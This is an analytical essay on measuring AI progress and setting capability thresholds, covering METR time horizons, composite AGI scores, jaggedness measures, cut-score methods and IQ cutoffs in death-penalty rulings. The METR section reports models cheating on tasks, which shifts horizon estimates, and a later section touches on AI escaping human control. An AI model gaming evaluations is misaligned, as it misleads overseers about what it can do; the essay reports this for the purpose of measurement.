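Here t is the time a person needs for a task, H is the model's horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response model again, with the logarithm of human time as task difficulty.

The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates with more tasks:

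| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend seems to bend upwards, since growth is faster in the more recent periods. But the periods overlap, so the newest models influence all three rows, and the last row has the fewest models. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, it was 165 days since 2023. METR attributes the difference to lower estimates for GPT-4 and higher ones for recent models, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

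A later fit gave 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file as accessed in October 2026. Growth has probably been faster since 2023 than before, but these figures don't show that it sped up noticeably again with the models added in early 2026.

The slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 129 days, a factor of 2.3 equals about 155 days of progress. A rule that took effect at a 40-hour horizon,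 for example, could therefore apply five months too early or too late, even if the slope were exactly right.

A noisy measurement can easily look like a jump, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Understanding AI notes that its horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months before. With a doubling time of 129 days, GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours should have grown to about 8 in that time. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 61 hours, which includes 8. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, released at around the same time or soon after, had horizons of about 6 hours, so there was no lasting jump across the industry.

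Equal multiples of time can also be unequal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models whose horizons crossed the 2-to-30-minute range would have seemed to improve faster than they did. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes in 2023, so this probably exaggerates the early part of the recent trend, but it can't explain growth beyond 30 minutes.

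The horizon also covers a narrow range of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If both horizons double every 129 days, visual computer use is about two years behind software.

By 2026 the test was becoming too short of long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks are that long. The estimates also depended on how METR treated cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

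In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A steady trend on tasks that a computer can mark is therefore weak evidence about whether judgement is improving smoothly, in jumps or hardly at all.

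### A change-point test with overlapping windows

Krakauer formally tested for a break in how benchmarks correlate, rather than for a jump in scores. Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component's share of the variance each time. The share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%.

The test uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each value and keeps a running total. For the sequence 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, the average is 3 and the running total is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The total peaks at the third value, just before the drop. The analyst then shuffles the sequence thousands of times to see how often chance produces a peak that high.

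Krakauer's test placed a change in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004. A second test, on the ratio between the first and second components, gave a p-value below 0.001. Normally, p-values this small would make chance an unlikely explanation.

But each value in the sequence uses the same models as the one before, plus one more. Neighbouring values are therefore nearly equal even if nothing has changed, and the sequence tends to drift slowly. Shuffling removes this smoothness, so the real sequence looks unusual compared with the shuffled ones.

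The test also can't distinguish a break from a steady trend. If twenty values rise by the same amount each time, the running total is furthest from zero after the tenth value. A shuffled sequence gets equally far only if the ten lowest values all come first or all come last. The chance of this is about 1 in 92,000, so the test would report a highly significant change point in the middle of a straight line.

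Krakauer acknowledges both problems. A better test would simulate many histories that contain no break, add the models one at a time in the same way, and see how often the running total gets as far from zero as it did in the real data.

Krakauer's other evidence of a break is that the general factor rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample, meaning that the weights of the five benchmarks shifted. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample rotates the factor by 5.6 degrees, so the shift is largely due to one unusual model.

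### Claude Mythos and one ability that moved ahead

An overall index can also miss a jump in a single ability. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw in software and exploiting a known flaw to mount an attack.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of its index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The gap between the two models showed up on newer, harder benchmarks. Both scored close to the maximum on older ones, which is partly why some people had thought they were equally good.

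Mythos Preview also had two versions. An early one was close to GPT-5.5 in performance, and the much stronger April version went to Anthropic's partners. If Anthropic had released both, the public record would show two smaller steps instead of one large one.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a pattern that resembles the 50-step example. It reports "continued improvement" on separate hacking challenges but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. A modest gain in reliability at each step could produce such a difference, but so could a new skill required for one step.

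The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models to secure their software, so they were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that AI tools had already checked, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's main practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. A direct test would compare old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

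Whether Mythos counts as a break in the trend depends partly on whether the chart plots performance against date or model size. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that it isn't a break after allowing for the model's greater size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models effectively is one. A model can arrive seven months ahead of the trend by date and still perform as its size would predict. The trend by date matters more to people who have to fix their software in time, while the trend by size matters more to a developer trying to predict how its next model will perform.

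Epoch AI's review came too early to establish a lasting jump in level, because only the modestly better Mythos 5 had followed Mythos by then. The jump would be established if later models from several companies stayed about seven months ahead of the old trend line. If they fell back to the line, Mythos would just have reached its level earlier than the trend predicted.

### Do any tier boundaries match a break?

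A tier boundary would be more convincing if researchers had found a break at the same place without using the boundary to look for it. There is no clear example so far.

Testing Levels of AGI would require scores that compare models with the same sample of skilled adults year after year, which neither the ECI nor the time horizon provides. OpenAI's "reasoners" stage comes closer to matching a break in the record. But models that reason at length arrived in September 2024, several months after the acceleration that Epoch AI found on its index, so they can't have started it. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations has no matching break either. The abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent appeared at different amounts of computation for different tasks and model families, so they offer little support for any single figure. Mythos moved ahead in one ability, so it doesn't support a boundary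 between levels of general ability.

The closest match is Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as that earlier rate and that AI is probably the main cause. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

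However, Anthropic defined this threshold as a change in slope, so finding such a change doesn't independently confirm that the threshold is in the right place. No evidence suggests that research works differently at 2.1 times the old rate than at 1.9. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to both sides of the threshold, so it is better established that the slope changed than that it crossed the threshold.

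## Combining uneven abilities into one level

Placing a system in a tier usually requires combining many scores into one. The rule for combining them matters mainly when a system's abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as those of current AI systems are. A model can be better than almost everyone at mathematics but unable to remember a conversation from the day before. A compensatory rule, such as an average, lets the model's strength in mathematics make up for its poor memory, while a conjunctive rule requires it to meet the threshold for both.

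### A score out of 100

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as AI with the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It gives ten points to each of ten domains, which come from the broad abilities in CHC theory:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
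| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Tell whether two short tunes are the same | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
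| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, copy text and do sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain score is a sum of smaller parts. GPT-5's score of 4 for working memory consists of full marks for text, a quarter for images, half for tasks that mix the two, and none for sound. The parts also have different scoring rules. A model gets both points for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, even if it is weak in the third. It gets four points for avoiding invented facts if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on a test called SimpleQA. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5's rate was above 30%. A later model would gain no points by cutting that rate to 6%, but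 would gain all four by cutting it to 4%.

The memory storage tests take place in a new session, because otherwise the model could reread the conversation. In one test, the model reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In others, it has to reproduce a phone number or apply a cipher it learned earlier. Testers switch off internet search and other external tools.

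People can run the tests by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. They also say that 100% means mastery of everything tested, a higher standard than having a college degree. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean it was 57% of the way to an ordinary graduate.

### What has changed since GPT-5

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best evidence about newer models comes from separate tests, which suggest that they are much better in several domains where GPT-5 was weak.

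AI models have improved most clearly at reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. By September 2026, GPT-6 had reached 95%, according to the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the test. Working memory has improved too. Haznitrama and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on a test of spatial working memory, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored below 0.3.

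Long-term memory is harder to judge because the software around a model can store information for it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% on the same games when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The second result also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. Both scores involve memory only within a single game. Astra invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening during the games, but Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, notes that the model discards this shorthand after use, so it can't build on it in later tasks. Although Forrester thinks AGI has arrived, it agrees that models don't yet adapt to a user's preferences over months.

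Memory storage is probably still among the weakest domains. A grader would have to decide whether a file of saved notes counts as memory or as an external tool. Hendrycks and colleagues treat searching stored documents as a workaround for missing memory, so a strict grader might give a low mark to a product that remembers its users quite well. Khoja, a co-author, thought in 2025 that ordinary engineering could close the other gaps but that memory storage needed a breakthrough.

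### Several totals from one profile

GPT-5's profile is still the best one for comparing rules because all its scores are public. The table also shows what would happen if only its memory storage score rose from 0 to 10.

| Rule | GPT-5 as published | With full marks for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57% | 67% |
| Median | 50% | 65% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 61% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 30% |
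| Domains with at least half marks | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Domains with at least 90% | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. Perfect memory would raise the arithmetic mean by 10 points and the geometric mean by 61. GPT-5 would fail a rule requiring half marks in every domain in both columns, because its scores for working memory, retrieval, vision and speed would still fall short.

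A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% whether the rule is the mean, the median, the geometric mean or the lowest domain, so the choice of rule makes no difference when deciding whether a system is an AGI. It matters a great deal when describing the progress of incomplete systems, which is what people use the 57% for.

A very high pass mark on a mean also works partly like a conjunctive rule. If ten domains are worth ten points each, a system with a total above 95% has lost fewer than five points, so it must have scored above half marks in every domain. A system with a total of 90% could have scored zero in one domain. Khoja's forecast of a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 is therefore a forecast about the weak domains as well as the average.

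### A measure that penalises imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the mean rewards specialists and hides failures. The proposed replacement averages over many rules, using a family called generalised means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For a system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another, these are 50%, 30% and 18%. The coherence score is the average of Mₚ as p runs from −1 to 1:

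coherence score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp

Fourati reports 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (The calculation for GPT-5 starts from a mean of 58%. The published profile, with its mean of 57%, gives about 23%.)

A zero score in any ability would make Mₚ zero whenever p is 0 or less. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks, which is why the published geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% instead of 0%. Fourati describes the floor as the smallest detectable competence, but raising it to 1% would increase GPT-5's coherence score from 23% to about 36%. No test that awards whole points can distinguish a millionth of human memory from a hundredth, so this increase comes largely from a technical setting.

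The measure also rises sharply when a system scores its first point in a domain. If GPT-5 passed just the story-recall test, its score for long-term memory storage would rise from 0 to 1, and its coherence score would jump from 23% to 48%. Raising it the rest of the way to 10 in memory storage would add only 13 more percentage points. Remembering one story probably doesn't make a system twice as general.

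A hypothetical system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage has a mean of 90% but a coherence score of 38%. A second system that gets 40% in every domain has a coherence score of 40%, so it ranks slightly higher. That ranking makes sense if the system is meant to replace a colleague who has to learn on the job, but hardly anyone would choose the second system to help with a piece of research that fits into one session.

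As evidence for the measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results than its mean of 58% is, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning tasks. But the benchmark scores depend on how hard the chosen questions are, so two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing. The comparison is even weaker now that leading models score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, because a model that scores zero in a memory domain couldn't get above 38% for coherence however well it did on the puzzles.

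Fourati also applied the geometric mean inside GPT-5's domains. Reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, and hearing from 60% to about 1%. Hearing fell so far because GPT-5 transcribed speech perfectly but scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. This shows that a domain score can hide as much as a total can. The new scores are less convincing as corrections, since 1% understates the hearing of a system that transcribes speech perfectly. Under this rule, any ability will score near zero if somebody divides it finely enough to find one thing the system can't do.

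### Which rule suits which model of ability

A strong general factor makes different rules rank models more similarly, but the rules can still place the same model in different tiers. Suppose that three models take three tests. The first model scores 2, 4 and 6, the second scores 4, 6 and 8, and the third scores 6, 8 and 10. The tests correlate perfectly across the models, so the mean and the lowest score rank the models in the same order. But if the pass mark is 5, two models pass on the mean and only one passes on the lowest score. The very large first component that Krakauer found across five benchmarks is therefore a reason to expect similar rankings from different rules, but it doesn't show that the rules will place a model in the same tier.

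Conjunctive rules make most sense when a task needs several abilities at once and no other ability can substitute for a missing one. The chance of finishing such a task is the product of the separate success rates, as in the 50-step example, and the geometric mean summarises this product. Domain scores aren't success rates, though, so 4 out of 10 for vision doesn't mean that 40% of visual steps will succeed. Huxiu describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the system fell behind on the rent and approved time off without proper checks, failures that better product descriptions would not have offset.

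Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison supports a conjunctive rule, but their headline score is a mean. They say they use the mean for convenience, and they warn that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

Compensatory rules are easier to justify when tools can replace the missing ability. A model that invents facts can look them up instead, and a model that forgets can work from a long document containing everything it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long documents, for example, take a lot of computation to process and stop working well when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

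Astra's two scores suggest that the dispute is partly about what to test, since the same model gained 37 points when the surrounding software retained its reasoning. Testers who score the complete system, as DeepMind's cognitive framework does, can check whether it performs the functions of memory, such as following an instruction from last month. A system that passes has no weakness to offset, and skill at mathematics shouldn't hide a failure. These testers also need to state separately what each test is for, because a researcher studying how the model itself learns would still want to switch the tools off.

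### Equal weights are a choice

CHC theory supplies the list of domains but not their weights. Aguilera Briones points out that the theory predates the dispute over AGI and is independent of it, while the adaptation of the tests and the weighting came later. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Different weights can change the total substantially. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other domains split the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest, it would score 44%. A university might reasonably prefer the first weighting for judging a study aid, while a company that wanted a long-term assistant might prefer the second.

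Even when domains have equal weights, some abilities count more than others, because one weakness can lower scores in several domains. The tests of vision, working memory, long-term memory and reasoning all use images. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests that GPT-5 lost some of its reasoning points because of weak vision. A framework designer can check for this by testing the same skill with more than one kind of input.

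The right weights also depend on which tasks people bring to the system. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 metres and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the journey on the longer, weaker spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counts each gap once will therefore understate the gaps users typically encounter. Doubling the number of supports halves every gap, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones, which may be why better models keep producing surprising failures.

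In the bridge example, the user can't see where the supports are. A user who can see them will cross the short spans and avoid the long ones, and may get a lot of value from a bridge that would be too risky to cross blindly. Unlike an average, a list of strengths and weaknesses can help users do this.

### Dangerous or valuable with a zero

Under a conjunctive rule, a system with no long-term memory stays at the bottom level whatever else it can do. This makes the rule strict as a test of general intelligence but very lenient as a warning of danger, because one weakness can keep the level low however many strengths the system has.

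Hendrycks and colleagues list types of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems that can create pandemic pathogens or carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks. They also distinguish economic value from general intelligence, since a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. Recent models are already very strong in some areas and obviously weak in others. A second Huxiu article, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports that Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test that resembles ordinary office work.

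For danger, a better rule is to raise the alarm if *any* of the listed threats becomes possible. A single threat may still require several abilities together, such as planning, programming and specialist knowledge. But a score for music or long-term memory should count only if the attack depends on that ability. Even then, evaluators have to consider who is using the system. A person planning an attack can keep notes for a model that forgets, so a gap that stops the model from acting alone may not stop it from helping someone.

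### Measuring unevenness itself

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, January 2026) proposes reporting how unevenly a system performs relative to people. For each task, the evaluator subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation. The evaluator caps these values at 3 in either direction so that a few superhuman results don't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped values across all tasks.

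In the paper's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two scores, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91, so its abilities seem more even.

Part of that change may come from the test. Gemini 3 Pro had 14.25 of the 15 marks in mathematics, and even a perfect score would have been only 2.50 standard deviations above average. Its mathematics score had almost no room to rise, so better visual reasoning was bound to shrink the gap. The limit of 3 has a similar effect, since a model far beyond every human at everything would have an index of 0 even if it were much better at some tasks than others. A system that is equally bad at everything would also have an index of 0, so the index means little without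 the profile or at least an average beside it.

Morris and colleagues also describe a level of AGI as a floor of general ability with spikes above it. This favours a conjunctive reading of "Levels of AGI", which originally left open how to combine abilities into one level. They suggest that a rising floor may give early warning of dangerous spikes, and that a very uneven system may be less able to escape human control because it needs people to fill its gaps. They expect uneven systems to work alongside human workers and smoother ones to replace workers more suddenly. These hypotheses are plausible, but Morris and colleagues offer no data on them. They also think that sharp spikes in certain fields could transform society before the floor reaches human level everywhere, so the floor can't be the only thing to watch.

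### When to publish a profile

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the profile as well as the total, which is easy because ten domain scores fit on one line. Deciding whether to announce a level at all is harder.

A publisher can check whether a single level is a fair summary by calculating it under several defensible rules and sets of weights. Suppose a ladder has four levels, divided at 25%, 50% and 75%. GPT-5 reaches the third level on its mean of 57% but only the first on its coherence score of 23%. Its level would depend mostly on the publisher's choice of rule, so it is better to publish only the profile. If GPT-5 had full marks for memory storage, its mean, median, geometric mean and coherence score would all fall between 61% and 67%. "Level 3" would then be a fair summary, provided that the publisher also reported the 30% for speed.

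A profile is also better when readers will use the system for different things, when an important domain is close to zero, or when nobody has tested one of the domains. An untested domain should be left blank, because entering a zero or omitting it from the average would be guessing the result.

Some decisions need a single answer, such as whether a company may use a system to run a warehouse unsupervised. The company should choose the abilities that the job requires, set a minimum for each, and let a high score in one offset a low score in another only where a trial shows that it can. It should fix these rules before seeing the scores, because someone who chose them afterwards could get almost any level from a profile as uneven as GPT-5's.

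## Placing a threshold and allowing for measurement error

A company that has chosen which abilities matter and how to combine them still has to decide what score is too high. If ability is continuous, there is no natural cutoff in the scores, so someone has to choose one and be able to defend it.

In *Setting Performance Standards*, Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) relay a distinction that the measurement theorist Michael Kane draws for exams. A performance standard is the least ability that is adequate for some purpose, while a passing score is the point on a test's scale that represents it. In AI policy, the capability threshold is the standard and the trigger is the passing score. The trigger can be very indirect evidence that a model has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluators can't watch an amateur build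 a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Someone must then justify the claim that a particular score on that test corresponds to the danger.

### Three ways to set a pass mark

Testing bodies have standard procedures for choosing a cut score, the point on a continuous scale that separates two categories. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* (Zieky and Perie) describes eight of these procedures, and three of them cover the main ideas.

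In the Angoff method, a panel of expert judges first agrees on what a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass, can do. Each judge then estimates what percentage of such candidates would get each question right. Where the estimates differ widely, a judge with a high estimate and a judge with a low one explain their reasons, and all the judges may revise their estimates. A judge's cut score is the sum of their estimates. If the estimates for four questions are 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%, the cut score is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4, or 2.6 marks out of 4. The panel's cut score is the mean or median of the judges' cut scores.

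The bookmark method orders the questions by difficulty, as estimated with an item response model. Each judge reads from the easiest onwards and places a bookmark where a borderline candidate would stop being likely to answer correctly. "Likely" usually means a chance of at least 67%. With a discrimination of 1, a person has a 67% chance on a question when their ability is ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.7 units, above its difficulty. With a 50% convention, the same bookmark would give a threshold 0.7 units lower, so the judges need to know which figure applies before they start.

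In the contrasting-groups method, judges assess people instead of questions. They sort test takers into qualified and unqualified on the basis of their work, without seeing their scores. The analyst calculates the percentage qualified at each score, smooths the percentages by averaging across neighbouring scores, and sets the cut at the score where half the test takers are qualified. This treats passing an unqualified person and failing a qualified one as equally bad. If passing an unqualified person is twice as bad, the cut moves up to the score where 67% are qualified, and if it is three times as bad, to the score where 75% are. Zieky and Perie think this method has the strongest rationale, because it is the only one that lets the analyst estimate how often each mistake will happen. It also needs the most data, ideally at least 100 people in each category.

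### How far panels disagree

Zieky and Perie say that no "true" cut score exists, and that equally expert and well-meaning panels will choose different ones.

The choice of procedure can matter more than the choice of judges. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, Yim and Shin (2020) had 16 nursing professors judge two Korean practice exams. The resulting cut scores were 74.4 and 76.8, compared with a traditional pass mark of 60%. Many students who passed under the old rule would presumably have failed under the new one.

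Discussion brings judges closer to agreement, but it is slow. In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* (Kim, Kang and Park, 2022), the panel took five rounds and 800 minutes to converge on a cut score for Korea's medical licensing exam. Agreement also doesn't prove that the cut score is accurate, since judges may defer to a confident colleague.

With a larger panel, the threshold depends less on which judges happen to take part. If individual judges' cut scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of their average is 8/√8, or 2.8 points, with 8 judges and 2.1 points with 15. A simulation study, *Insights into the Angoff method*, recommends at least 15 judges for exams of 80 or more questions and about 30 for exams of only ten questions.

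Nobody can check a cut against the truth, so test makers have to defend it by showing how it was chosen and how it performs. Under the professional standards that Cizek and colleagues quote, they should document the judges' qualifications and training, how far the judges agreed, and whether they worked independently. They should also report the measurement error near the cut and the percentage of test takers who would land in the same category on a retest. Usually the judges only recommend a cut, and a separate body with legal authority adopts or changes it. This division of labour suits AI well, because biologists can say what a score implies about a model's abilities but have no special standing to decide how many false alarms society should accept.

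### Expert panels for AI thresholds

AI developers don't seem to have used any of these three methods to set a capability threshold, at least in public. The closest example is an illustration in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Its sample text describes an imaginary panel of eight biosecurity experts who agree, after three rounds, that a score of 45–65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. A panel of eight would be small by the standards of medical exams.

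Researchers have also applied AI to psychometrics, using it as the judge in standard setting. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten faculty members with five language models on an exam for medical students. The average estimates were almost identical, at 69.1% and 68.9%. But the candidates were human, and the models may have been trained on a great deal of text about what medical students find hard.

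Applying Angoff to AI would be harder. *Angoff anchor statements* argues that the method depends on what judges picture when asked to imagine a minimally acceptable candidate. Examiners have met hundreds of students, but nobody has seen a model that is only just dangerous. The questions that are hard for people also often differ from those that are hard for models, so experts could easily misjudge which questions such a model would get right.

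A version of contrasting groups looks more promising. Evaluators could have novices attempt a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, with help from models of varying strength. Experts would judge each result without knowing which model had helped, and evaluators would then look for the benchmark score at which novices begin to succeed. This would be expensive, and it only works if the two tasks are similar, but it ties the score to an outcome people care about.

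Whichever method a developer uses, it should set the threshold before the results come in, because after that everyone knows which threshold would let the model launch. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says that evaluators should agree on thresholds at the design stage, not debate them during the evaluation.

### The standard error of measurement

Suppose the cut is settled. A test taker's score will still vary from one sitting to the next, with luck, mood and the choice of questions. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between an observed score and the score that error-free measurement would give:

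standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of scores in the population, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that isn't error. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15. With a reliability of 0.95, which is very good, the standard error is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. A range of two standard errors either side of a score, roughly a 95% interval, is therefore more than 13 points wide. For someone who scores 74, the range is about 67 to 81.

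### An IQ of 70 and the death penalty

American courts have spent more than twenty years dealing with rigid cutoffs applied to scores with an error of this size. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disabilities is unconstitutional, but left the states to decide who qualifies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the clinical definition the Court cited requires well below average intellectual functioning, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and onset before age 18.

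Florida courts refused to consider other evidence of intellectual disability if a person's IQ score was above 70. Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, so the courts applied this rule to him. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down the rule, holding that courts must read a score as a range and that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number". Three years later, in *Moore v. Texas*, it applied the same reasoning to a man with a score of 74 and a range of 69 to 79. Because the range included 70, the Texas court had to consider how he coped with daily life.

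The Court kept the threshold, but a score close to it now leads to a fuller inquiry instead of settling the question.

It didn't say how wide the range should be. With a standard error of 3.4, a score of 74 has a 68% interval of about 71 to 77, which excludes 70, but a 95% interval that includes it. It also didn't say what to do with several scores, a question that came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith, on death row in Alabama for murder, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal trial court called it a close case, also considered Smith's schooling and everyday functioning, and found Smith intellectually disabled.

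The Supreme Court heard the case but dismissed it on 21 May 2026 without answering the question it raised. The lower court's decision stands, which effectively spares Smith from execution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026).

Justice Alito, dissenting, listed three acceptable ways to combine test results: a composite score, the median, and an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. He rejected using the bottom of the error range around the lowest score, which would count a person who had scored 100 several times and 71 once as possibly disabled. Justice Sotomayor replied that none of the experts at trial had combined the scores by any formula, and that the parties agreed no single method was required.

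The justices also disagreed about whether test scores are more likely to be too low or too high. Alito cited psychologists who trust higher scores more, since anxiety, illness or lack of effort can lower a score and hardly anything raises it. Sotomayor cited a professional association's argument that when several scores are all far below average, the true score may be lower than any of them.

Simple arithmetic supports a version of the association's point. Scoring around 74 on five tests is rarer than scoring 74 on one, so a composite that ranks people on all five together is lower than the average of the five scores. Smith's scores average 74.6. If the tests correlate at 0.9, his composite is 73.5, with a 95% interval of about 69 to 78. If they correlate at 0.95, it is 74.1, with an interval of 71 to 77. Under Alito's approach, a court could reject Smith's claim on the composite alone only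 if the whole interval was above 70, so Smith's life could have depended on the correlation between the tests, which nobody at the trial had discussed.

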